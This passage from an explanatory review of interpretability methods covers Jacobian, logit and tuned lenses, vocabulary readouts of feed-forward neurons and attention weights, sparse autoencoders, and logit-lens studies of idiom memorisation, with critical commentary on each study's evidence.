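For France and Paris in the toy model, c is (1, 0.25), the swapped version is (0.25, 1), and the state changes from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2). A real hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and the swap leaves any component at right angles to the two vectors unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes double the change. They use the swap mostly to test intermediate steps, for example by exchanging the spider for an ant in the question about legs.

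### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses on six kinds of prompt: two-hop questions, passages that evoke an unnamed concept, questions in other languages, arithmetic, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. Each prompt has a known intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the expected output. For each prompt, they fixed a position in advance and checked whether each lens ranked this word in its top k at any layer, for a range of k.

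The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions and unnamed concepts, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on unnamed concepts and couplets. For both, the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, where a prediction of the next token reveals little about what the model has computed.

The lenses also differ in which layers they work at. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.

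| Depth | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Mostly noise | Mostly noise | Dominated by its constant vector |
| 38–58 | Begins to show intermediate words | Mostly noise | Tends to show the expected output |
| 62–92 | Shows intermediate words | Begins to show them too | Still tends to show the expected output |
| Above 92 | Next token | Next token | Next token |

On a two-hop question with the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some readouts. Gurnee and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the other lenses' weaknesses, so the six-way comparison is better evidence, though they designed that too. They still describe the logit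 lens as very useful in practice.

They then tested whether the model relies on the directions each lens finds. On two-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. Swaps along J-lens directions also changed the answer more often in all three sizes of Claude they tried.

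The order reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens does this best in every layer, as expected from its training. The J-lens does worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the model. Next-token prediction is therefore a poor guide to how well a lens finds intermediate steps.

### Which layer should the Jacobian aim at?

The definition of J_ℓ uses the final hidden state, but Gurnee and colleagues' default lens on Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer earlier. Including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier, perhaps because that layer specialises in adjusting next-token probabilities. The lens also found intermediate words slightly more often when it stopped at the penultimate layer. Holding the attention pattern fixed during the backward pass gave directions with somewhat larger effects on the output, but otherwise the variants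 performed similarly.

The drawback of stopping early is that the J-lens ignores the last layer. The Jacobian at the target layer is exactly the identity, as *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* notes, so there the J-lens is the logit lens and applies the unembedding matrix to a state in the penultimate layer's format. This may be harmless in Sonnet 4.5. But in many of the open models that Belrose and colleagues examined, the last layer sharply changed the statistics of the hidden states, so a lens that leaves it out could give misleading readings.

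Small mistakes in this set-up are hard to notice. Four attempts at computing the Olmo lenses were wrong, yet each produced plausible readouts. The errors were found only by comparing the results with a published lens. In one attempt, the code recorded the state entering a layer instead of the state leaving it. The resulting matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the correct one, so the difference could be mistaken for noise.

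### Are the early layers really empty?

The J-lens shows little in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Gurnee and colleagues consider two explanations: the model may hold no words in a readable form there, or the lens may not work that far from the output.

One of their experiments, which measured the hidden states directly rather than through the J-lens, suggests that something changes in the model about a third of the way through its layers. They replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state changed fairly smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

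But some of the error in early layers comes from the J-lens itself. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) introduces the R-lens, which differs only in how the derivatives pass back through the model. It treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, does the same for part of the feed-forward layer's nonlinear function, and divides credit equally where two signals multiply each other. These changes should keep errors from building up over many layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens ranked "Japan" highly at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the J-lens did so only by layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000.

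A word like "sushi" suggests Japan whatever the question is, so an early "Japan" may not be a step towards the answer. The post also reports interventions on 30 two-hop questions. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate word lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. When the removal covered only the first half of the layers, the exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward networks for each token. The R-lens also found intermediate words more often than the J-lens, except in the smallest model of each type, and its lead was greatest in the largest model, the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Early layers evidently hold some readable words, and the J-lens misses many of them.

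### Does it work on other models?

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, built from 25 prompts with the penultimate layer as the target. It also describes a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, built from four prompts in about an hour on eight GPUs. Far fewer than a thousand prompts seem to be enough, since a J-lens built from ten beat both other lenses in Gurnee and colleagues' tests.

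The Jacobian lens had mixed results on the 27-billion-parameter model. It worked on questions in other languages and on misspelled words, both for reading the intermediate word and for changing the output. It failed on couplets and arithmetic, which the reviewer thinks may reflect a mistake in the experiment or a weaker model. Scores for unnamed concepts were low, but the reviewer counts this as a success because the test accepted only one word per passage and related words ranked well. On two-hop questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word, so the test could not show that the model used the intermediate step. The questions may have been too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose vectors are closely related.

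The reviewer nevertheless says that the core claims replicated, and is convinced that models store intermediate results in a form that the J-lens can partly read. Judging by the six types of prompt alone, I think that's generous, because only two of them worked clearly.

The J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. An independent researcher fitted J-lenses to GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium and measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of the 23 layers of the medium one, and the two were nearly equal at the remaining layer. Using five times as many texts made no difference. The J-lens came last on this measure in Sonnet 4.5 too, so the result hardly contradicts Gurnee and colleagues. The plain logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

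A second measure in the same test, closer to the J-lens's purpose, was the probability each lens gave to the words that followed one to five positions later. The J-lens gave them much lower probabilities than the logit lens did, which counts against it as a guide to what GPT-2 will say soon. But a word the model uses in an intermediate step may never appear in the text, and the J-lens's scores aren't calibrated forecasts of particular words. Neither measure tests whether the lens can find a known intermediate word that doesn't appear in the text, and the smallest GPT-2 models may rarely compute one. It is therefore still unclear whether the J-lens is useful on models of this size.

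### The choice of texts

In the toy model, the J-lens switched from "France" to "Paris" once more than half of the prompts asked for capitals. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Readout Prism* that the choice of texts used to fit the lens matters in real models too. They fitted separate J-lenses on English and Chinese web text and applied both to the same hidden states from 80 prompts. In Ministral-3-8B, an open model from Mistral, the two lenses gave different top tokens on 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language differed on only 1–10%.

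In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51–80% of prompts with 100 texts each, and tripling the number of texts barely changed this. English and German lenses also disagreed, on up to 87% of prompts at one layer, even though He and colleagues left out words that look alike in the two languages. A lens fitted by ridge regression, a close relative of the tuned lens, had the same problem.

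The choice of lens matters for claims about which language a model thinks in. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the Chinese antonym of "small", Gurnee et al.'s J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, and they suggest that the model in some sense thinks in English. He et al. gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK. At layer 26, the English lens showed "London" and the Chinese lens showed 伦敦 (London) from the same hidden state. On 39 of the 80 prompts, the English lens showed mostly Latin script across the layers, while the Chinese lens showed mostly Chinese, so the readout alone isn't enough to determine which language the model is using.

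Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the English vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and the model's Chinese answer changed to the word for "long". This intervention is stronger evidence, since the model's later layers responded to the change. But the review raises a concern about the multilingual results in general, which is that the vectors for an English word and its translation may point in similar directions. A swap in English may therefore partly swap the Chinese words too.

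He and colleagues built the Sparse Readout Prism to find what such translations have in common. It approximates each row of the unembedding matrix as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a shared set. A token's score is a dot product with its row, so the score splits into one contribution per feature plus a small remainder. "London" and 伦敦 have different rows but can share features, and in this example the same feature contributed most to both.

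On prompts where the English and Chinese lenses gave different tokens, the same feature contributed most in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral. Many of these disagreements are therefore partly differences in wording, and comparing features would make the interpretation depend less on the texts used to build the lens. The agreement is weaker in earlier layers. At layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, the earliest layer He and colleagues tested in that model, the two lenses gave different tokens on 80% of prompts and the same feature contributed most on only 26%, so at least some of those disagreements are probably more than differences in translation.

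## What do feed-forward layers write, in terms of words?

A vocabulary readout can be applied to what a layer adds to the residual stream, as well as to the resulting hidden state. It can also be applied, without any input text, to the fixed weight vectors from which the layer builds that addition. Most such work concerns feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer layer.

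### Keys, values and sub-updates

Call a feed-forward layer's two matrices K and V, with one row per neuron in each, and its nonlinear function f. Leaving out constant terms, the output for an input x is

FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_n v_n

where m_i = f(x · k_i), and k_i and v_i are neuron i's rows. The dot product of the input with k_i sets the neuron's activation, m_i, and the layer adds v_i scaled by that activation. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe the layer as a memory in which each key k_i detects a pattern and each value vector v_i holds what the layer retrieves. Unlike in an ordinary lookup table, many entries respond at once. The scaled vector m_i v_i is a sub-update.

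Version B of the toy model is a feed-forward layer with one neuron. Its key is (1, 0) and its value vector is (−0.5, 1). For the hidden state (2, 0.5), the activation is 2 and the sub-update is (−1, 2). The unembedding matrix gives France the highest score for the key and Paris the highest for the value vector, so we could label the neuron "France → Paris" from its weights alone.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, work out how a sub-update changes the readout's probabilities. If e_w is token w's row of the unembedding matrix, the token's probability is proportional to exp(e_w · x) before the sub-update and to

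exp(e_w · x) × exp(e_w · m_i v_i)

after it. The sub-update therefore multiplies each token's probability by exp(e_w · m_i v_i), before softmax rescales the results. The exponent is the product of a static score, e_w · v_i, and a dynamic coefficient, m_i. The static score is different for each token but never changes with the input. The coefficient changes with the input but is the same for every token. As long as the activation is positive, a value vector therefore always ranks the vocabulary in the same order.

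In the toy model, the static scores are −1 for France, 2 for Paris and 0.5 for "the". With a coefficient of 2, the factors are 0.14, 54.6 and 2.7. After rescaling, France falls from 79% to 4% and Paris rises from 4% to 79%. "The" stays at about 18% despite its positive score, because the total also grew by a factor of 2.7. A token's probability rises only if its factor is above the average, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities, so Geva and colleagues are simplifying when they treat a positive score as raising a token's probability.

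The formula leaves out the final normalisation. In GPT-2, reading each value vector with and without normalisation gives two lists of 30 top tokens that overlap by 64.5% on average.

### What activates a neuron, and what it adds

The 2020 study used a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons at random from each layer and computed their activations at every point in every sentence of the training data. For each neuron, they kept the 25 text fragments that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 fragments shared.

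All 160 keys had at least one identifiable pattern, with an average of 3.6 per key. One key in layer 1 responded to fragments ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to fragments about television shows. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word, while from layer 10 upwards they mostly concerned meaning. In a test on 1,600 keys, deleting a fragment's last word affected the activation less in the upper layers, which supports this division.

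Three fragments out of 25 is a low threshold, however, and the students did not annotate random directions for comparison. Similar texts tend to produce similar hidden states, so even a random direction might match a few fragments with something in common.

If a key detects a pattern, its value vector might favour the word that follows the pattern. Geva and colleagues took the fragment that activated each key most and checked whether the value vector's top token was the next word. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the agreement rose quickly, to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for random guessing. Keys and values in the upper layers are clearly related, but more than 96% of value vectors there still had a different top token. The test is strict because it uses one fragment per key and accepts only one word out of about 270,000, so a value vector that favours weekdays in general would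 usually fail it.

Value vectors with a very concentrated readout matched the next word more often. Of the 100 most concentrated, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 had a top token that came next in at least one of their key's 50 strongest fragments. One had the top token "part", which came next in 92% of its key's fragments, including one that ended "owing in large". Another had "line", which came next in 84%, including after "one ship of the". Neurons like these seem to store set phrases, and researchers have tested that idea by zeroing sub-updates while a model completes an idiom.

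The near-zero agreement in lower layers could mean that those layers use a different format, as the drift that Belrose and colleagues measured would suggest. But a value vector can also affect the output indirectly, through later neurons whose keys respond to it, and its static scores don't measure that effect.

Geva and colleagues then studied how the sub-updates combine, using 4,000 text fragments the model had not seen in training. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active. In every layer, the top token of the layer's output was not the top token of any single value vector in at least about 68% of cases. This is to be expected when many lists of scores are added together. If one value vector scores three tokens 4, 3 and 0 and another scores them 0, 3 and 4, the sum puts the middle token first, although neither vector did. When the output's top token did match a value vector's,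 it was often a very common word, such as "the" or "of", or the text was under five tokens long.

A feed-forward layer's output usually gives its highest score to a different token from the one ranked first in the residual stream. Adding the output to the stream usually leaves the stream's top token unchanged. When the top token does change, the new one is rarely the token that the layer's output scored highest. Geva and colleagues suggested that the layer might work by veto, lowering the top token's score so that another token can replace it.

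### Do value vectors name concepts?

In 2022 Geva and colleagues sampled ten value vectors per layer from the WikiText model and from a 12-layer GPT-2, and listed the top 30 tokens for each. They asked graduate students to find groups of at least four tokens with something in common. One GPT-2 value vector, for example, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. As a control, the students did the same for random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, and for whole feed-forward outputs.

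| Share of top tokens that fitted a concept | WikiText model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 39.4% | 46% |
| Whole-layer outputs, not counting common words and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The students evidently find patterns in noise, but the value vectors compare better when the patterns are broken down by type. In the WikiText model, every pattern in the random vectors was a group of names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, concepts based on meaning covered 24.9% of the value vectors' tokens and 4% of the random vectors'. The remaining patterns, which covered about 12% of tokens in both, were grammatical, so the whole difference came from meaning. A grammatical pattern in a GPT-2 value vector is therefore weak evidence that the vector encodes anything.

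The judgements can also include words that don't clearly fit a concept and miss words that do. In one example from the WikiText model, a student put 24 of the 30 tokens under "positions/directions", including "lead", "Pre" and "upperparts". The same student left out "hind", probably because the definition supplied with it described a fish. Geva and colleagues think the task leads people to miss concepts, since the words come without context and some groups require specialist knowledge.

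Concepts appeared in every layer, including the lower ones, where value vectors had almost never predicted the next word. These results are compatible because a vector can raise the scores of words related to a topic without raising the score of the particular word that comes next. Later layers probably use some of these additions, and feed-forward layers seem to add related concepts to the hidden state of a named subject before the model retrieves a fact about it.

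Once common words and punctuation are excluded, the top words of whole-layer outputs are harder to interpret than those of random vectors, partly because each output adds up hundreds of word lists. Geva and colleagues also found small groups of value vectors with extreme effects, together less than 2% of the total in each model. Some promote common words and occur throughout the model, while others promote very rare words and occur in the upper layers. When strongly active, these vectors can dominate the layer's list. Direct logit attribution measures the layer's effect on a chosen word, which can be informative even when the list of top words is not.

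### Promotion or veto?

A test of the veto idea used two kinds of event in the WikiText model and a 24-layer GPT-2. In a saturation event, a feed-forward layer moves the model's eventual output token to the top of the readout, where it stays until the last layer. In an elimination event, the layer moves the top token out of first place. For each event, the test measured the scores that the layer's ten largest sub-updates gave to the token that rose or fell.

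In GPT-2, a token rising to the top received an average score of 1.3 from the ten sub-updates, with a highest score of 8.5 and a lowest of −4.9. A token losing first place received an average of 0.1, with a highest score of 4.0 and a lowest of −3.6. The losing token was therefore hardly pushed down overall and fell because other tokens overtook it, which fits promotion better than a veto. The pattern was less clear in the WikiText model, where average scores were close to zero in both kinds of event and only the highest scores differed much (1.2 for rising tokens and 0.5 for losing ones).

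However, the ten largest sub-updates typically account for only about 5% of the combined size of all the sub-updates in a layer. Ten random sub-updates in GPT-2 gave a rising token an average of only 0.01 each, but a layer has 4,096 sub-updates. At that rate, the rest would together add about 41, more than the 13 from the ten largest. Many small negative scores could likewise push a token down without showing up in this test. In the last few layers, some of the largest sub-updates also gave the leading token strongly negative scores, so those layers do not work by promotion alone.

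### Turning value vectors up

If a value vector promotes the words in its readout, raising its activation should make the model use such words more often. Geva and colleagues tested this by trying to reduce toxic language in GPT-2. They spent under five minutes choosing ten value vectors with top tokens such as "peaceful", "respectful" and "thanks", and fixed their activations at 3. They had the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity classifier.

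The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. A filter that blocked a list of banned words lowered it to 46.9%, and an existing method, self-debiasing, lowered it to 37.2%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3.

As a rough control, a second set of ten vectors was drawn at random from the value vectors whose top tokens the classifier rated as harmless. Turning these up lowered toxicity only to 52.7%, so the particular words in the readout mattered. This is evidence that the readout predicts what a value vector does when it is forced to be active. It does not show that the model normally relies on the first ten neurons to avoid toxic text.

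Geva and colleagues also tested whether the largest sub-updates can be used to detect when the model's top prediction will no longer change, so that the remaining layers can be skipped. They grouped similar value vectors into clusters and recorded which clusters were active during these saturation events. On new text, the model stopped early when its active clusters resembled the recorded ones. The WikiText model skipped 20% of its layers this way and gave the same answer as the full model 94.1% of the time, about as good as classifiers trained on the hidden states. But the stopping rule uses only which clusters are active, not the words associated with them, so its success is little evidence that the vocabulary readouts are right.

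### Attention heads and whole matrices

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extend the readout to the rest of the model's weights. A single matrix, W_VO, describes how an attention head transforms the information it carries between positions. Multiplying W_VO by token vectors on both sides gives a score for every pair of tokens:

score(a, b) = e_a W_VO e_bᵀ

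This estimates how much attending to token a raises the logit of token b. A second matrix, W_QK, gives a similar table for how strongly one token attends to another. Each table for GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion entries, so Dar and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring pairs. In some heads, these pairs involved gender, geography or parts of words. They chose the heads by hand from the 384 in GPT-2 Medium, so we can't tell from the examples how many heads are readable.

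They also read feed-forward keys as words and compared each key's top 100 tokens with those of its value vector. Only about 5% of the pairs shared at least 15 tokens. Low overlap is not necessarily a failure, because a neuron that responds to France and promotes Paris could have two quite different lists.

They also trained the top three layers of a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then read the changes in the weights through the output vocabulary. Words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence" appeared in the changes to the feed-forward keys and to the attention matrices that read the hidden state. Surprisingly, they did not appear in the changes to the value vectors or attention output matrices, which write to the residual stream. This may be because the model classified reviews through a new classifier instead of the unembedding matrix, so the output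 of its last layers no longer had to correspond to words.

If the vocabulary provides a common format, it should also make different models comparable. Dar and colleagues compared copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. Each layer in one copy tended to match the same layer in the other when they compared weights through the vocabulary, but the matches looked random when they used the raw weights. In a harder test, they translated hidden states from one GPT-2 model and fed them to a film-review classifier built on another. Of 11 attempts, three reached about 70% accuracy and the rest stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. The shared format evidently preserves some of what a hidden state contains, but not reliably.

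*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) decomposes the unembedding matrix itself into its main directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the most coherent direction favoured old English spellings with the long s.

### Is a neuron the right unit?

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers train a separate network to find cleaner units, usually called features. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector from inside the model using a few active features out of many thousands. A transcoder learns to imitate a feed-forward layer, also with few features active at a time.

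Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared sparse autoencoder features with the model's own neurons. In one test, a language model describes a feature or neuron from the texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict its activity on new texts. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the sparse autoencoder features scored 0.78 and the neurons 0.71. Keeping only the ten most active neurons at each position raised the neurons' score to 0.77.

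Neurons in a model with random weights scored 0.68, though, so ordinary neurons barely outscored untrained ones. The ten most active neurons accounted for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, against 70% for the sparse autoencoder, so the gain in readability meant ignoring most of what the layer does. The autoencoder was also better at separating concepts that often occur together, such as gender and profession, although Ye and colleagues warn that this score is unstable. The neurons were better at keeping a simple concept in one unit instead of splitting it among several.

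One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind by hand, without knowing where they came from, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 35 of the autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features. Neurons therefore come close to sparse autoencoders partly because neither did well. The transcoder did better mostly because it had more features for surface patterns such as particular words. All of these tests are based on the texts that activate a unit, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a value vector's word list describes what the vector does.

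*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) found a larger gap in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where randomly chosen autoencoder features were significantly easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

Some of the disagreement may come from which activations each study examines. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when they looked only at the strongest activations, but noticeably harder when they sampled from the whole range. Transcoders also had features for specific word pairs, which were rare among neurons in ordinary models.

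They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. These copies are a minority of the features but are active much more often than the others. They are rare in early layers, but in late layers they account for over half of all feature activity in many of the models tested. Ye and colleagues had found few close matches in Gemma-2-2B, but they counted features without weighting them by activity, used a stricter threshold and looked at a middle layer.

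Intervention experiments also support treating the neuron as a unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They left a chosen set of neurons unchanged and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the behaviour, a result comparable to that of sparse autoencoders. When they used the coordinates of the layers' outputs instead of neuron activations, they needed about 100 times as many units. This fits the 2022 finding that whole-layer outputs are harder to read than the sub-updates that make them up.

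A neuron can be a useful unit and still serve several concepts. This is easier to see in newer models because their feed-forward layers are gated. Each neuron multiplies two signals from the input, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as positive. A negative activation reverses the neuron's static ranking of words, so the neuron promotes the words at the bottom of its list. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes such a neuron in Gemma-2-2B. It activates positively on text about plus and minus signs, where it promotes words such as "negative" and "positive". It activates negatively on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", where it promotes words such as "didn't", "until" and "waiting".

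The ROTATE method tries to split a neuron's weight vector into parts that each stand for one concept. It looks for a direction close to the original vector that gives a few tokens extreme scores and leaves the rest near the average. It then sets those tokens aside and searches again, up to 50 times. The resulting directions are called vocabulary channels. A language model wrote texts to match the channels' descriptions. These texts activated the neuron more than neutral texts did for 46–71% of the channels, compared with 33–49% for descriptions based on sparse autoencoders and 17–25% for random ones.

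On the output side, they removed one channel from a value vector and used Patchscopes to turn the rest into words. The removed channel's tokens became 87–90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent. This suggests a value vector can carry several separable groups of words, which a single ranked list mixes together.

The channels also differ greatly from the plain readout. In a sample of 20 neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues read the vectors that control when each neuron activates, and 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the plain readout's top 200. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, near the middle. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that the plain readout misses these concepts. But a token in the middle of the ranking gets a fairly ordinary score from the neuron's own vector, so some of the words may appear in the channels because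 the search rewards extreme scores. The texts written to match the descriptions are better evidence that the channels are real, but even in the best layer, 29% of the channels had texts that did not activate the neuron more than neutral texts did.

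## What does recall of a memorised phrase look like across the layers?

Some value vectors in upper feed-forward layers seem to hold the end of a set phrase, such as "part" after "owing in large". To see how a whole model completes such phrases, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, used a vocabulary readout to follow the missing word of English idioms through the layers of GPT-2 and BERT. They concluded that early layers retrieve the word from memory and later layers mainly make the model more confident in it.

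### Inputs that force recall

A correct prediction is usually weak evidence of memory, because a model can often work out a suitable next word from context and grammar. After "to get there fast, you can take this", the words "train", "road" and "highway" all make sense, and a model could produce any of them without having seen the sentence before. Haviv and colleagues therefore looked for sequences that meet two criteria:

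- Only one word correctly completes the prompt, whatever text comes before it.
- This is true only of the complete prompt. If a word is missing or different, other completions become possible.

Many idioms meet both criteria. General knowledge of English would allow any liquid after "crying over spilt", but the idiom allows only "milk". The second criterion excludes prompts that give the answer away. For example, a model might complete "it's raining cats and" with "dogs" just because the two animals often appear together.

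The idioms came from three existing datasets and a website, and the last word of each idiom was the target. Three filters then removed more than half of them. The first removed the 48.5% that had fewer than four words, since a short prompt such as "break a" can continue with "window" or "promise" as well as "leg". The second removed another 6.1% because at least three of four language models could predict the target from a fragment of the prompt. The third removed 1.6% because the target was too similar in meaning to a word in the prompt. The remaining 814 idioms form the IDIOMEM dataset.

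The filters only approximate the criteria. For example, "There's no such thing as a free" passed all three, though the next word could also be "press" or "market" instead of "lunch".

A model counts as having memorised an idiom if its top prediction is the target word, or the target's first token if the word has several tokens. By this test, GPT-2 Medium had memorised 364 of the idioms, GPT-2 Large 392, BERT Base 230 and BERT Large 305.

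A wrong prediction is weaker evidence, as Haviv and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may have stored an idiom and still fail to produce its last word. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) used a looser last-word test on newer models and also tested them on the idioms' meanings. For open models such as Qwen2.5-32B, an idiom counted as memorised if the first token of its last word was among the five most probable. Qwen2.5-32B chose the right meaning from five options for 93% of the English idioms that counted as memorised and 78% of those that didn't. Models can infer some meanings from the words, so these scores don't measure memory alone, but a group of "non-memorised" idioms probably includes many that the model has partly learned.

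### Rank first, probability later

Haviv and colleagues prompted models with memorised idioms, non-memorised idioms and Wikipedia fragments of similar length. They applied the logit lens after every layer and recorded the rank and probability of the token that the model finally predicted, counting ranks from zero. For a non-memorised idiom, this token is the model's incorrect prediction of the idiom's last word.

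In GPT-2 Large, the average rank of the memorised word fell from about 3,000 to nearly zero by around layer 20, while its probability stayed below 0.1. The probability then climbed steeply. Haviv and colleagues call these two phases candidate promotion and confidence boosting. The probability ended above 0.6 for memorised idioms in all four models, compared with about 0.2 for the other prompts, where the phases were less distinct.

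GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, so candidate promotion lasts until just past the middle of the model. That is a generous definition of "early".

The average rank also describes most of the idioms poorly. In GPT-2 Medium it started at about 6,000, but when Haviv and colleagues sorted the memorised idioms into seven clusters, one cluster with 55% of them already had a low rank at the start, so the readout could show little promotion for those idioms. If their ranks were close to zero, the remaining idioms must have started at about 13,000 on average. The rise in probability was more consistent, appearing in all seven clusters.

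### Is the pattern specific to memory?

Softmax can produce two apparent phases even when every layer does the same thing. Suppose a vocabulary contains the right word and 50,000 others, all the others have a logit of 0, and each layer adds 1 to the right word's logit x. The right word takes first place after one layer. Its probability is

e^x / (e^x + 50,000)

which is 0.3% after five layers, 6% after eight, 31% after ten and 77% after twelve. The graph shows a long flat stretch and then a sudden rise, although nothing changed in how the layers work.

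The same example shows why the phases might look less distinct for other prompts. A final probability of 0.2 requires a logit of about 9.4, and 0.6 requires about 11.2. If the logit stops at 9.4, the probability curve ends before most of its steep rise. Real layers are less uniform than those in the example, but the shape of the curves alone can't show that GPT-2 switches from retrieving a word to boosting it.

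The way the groups were chosen also means that they differ in both memory and confidence, since the memorised group contains only correct predictions and models tend to be more confident when they are right. The two criteria give good reason to think that memory produced these predictions, but either memory or confidence could explain the difference between the curves.

The classifiers that Haviv and colleagues trained illustrate this. Given the predicted token's rank and probability at each layer, a logistic regression had to tell memorised idioms from non-memorised ones. It was right about 77–84% of the time on balanced test sets, where guessing would score 50%. The results for separate sets of features were as follows:

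| Information given to the classifier | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | BERT Base | BERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at every layer | 84.6% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 77.6% |
| Rank at every layer | 63.2% | 59.5% | 73.3% | 64.5% |
| Probability at the last layer only | 79.5% | 83.3% | 77.7% | 74.2% |

Most of the classifier's accuracy comes from the last layer's probability. Because the labels record whether the model's answer was right, the classifier mainly measures how well the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Adding the earlier layers' probabilities raised the classifier's accuracy by 0.7 to 6.5 percentage points, so they contain some further information. The ranks, which are the evidence for candidate promotion, are much less useful, and adding them to the probabilities slightly lowered the classifier's accuracy for every model.

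A better control would be a set of equally confident predictions that don't require memory, such as repeating a name from earlier in the prompt. Later studies only partly provide this control. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, applied the logit lens to longer passages from the training data of six model families. For both memorised and unmemorised passages, probabilities rose gradually in early layers and jumped in later ones, so Chen et al. attribute the jump to how models generate output in general.

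Memorised tokens had much higher probabilities in the later layers, often by more than 0.5. However, Chen and colleagues also defined their groups by correctness, counting a passage as memorised if the model got all 32 of the next tokens right and unmemorised if it got none right. The gap could therefore again reflect confidence.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) used the logit lens to compare answers from memory with answers supplied in the prompt. In every model family it tested, the two kinds of answer separated decisively only in the second half of the network. If memory is retrieved earlier than that, the logit lens does not show it clearly.

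### Token frequency and early ranks

At the first layer, memorised words had worse average ranks than the predictions for other prompts (6,000 against 3,000 in GPT-2 Medium, and 3,000 against 1,500 in GPT-2 Large). This may be because idioms can end in rare words such as "molehill", while ordinary text often continues with common ones.

Haviv and colleagues tested this and found only a weak correlation between a token's first-layer rank and its frequency in Wikipedia (about −0.2 in three models and 0.15 in BERT Large). They suggest instead that early layers can promote ordinary predictions using shallow patterns such as common word pairs, whereas an idiom requires the whole prompt. This may be right, but the weak correlation doesn't rule out a strong nonlinear relationship with frequency. They used a Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, and word frequencies are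 extremely uneven, with a few words accounting for much of any text.

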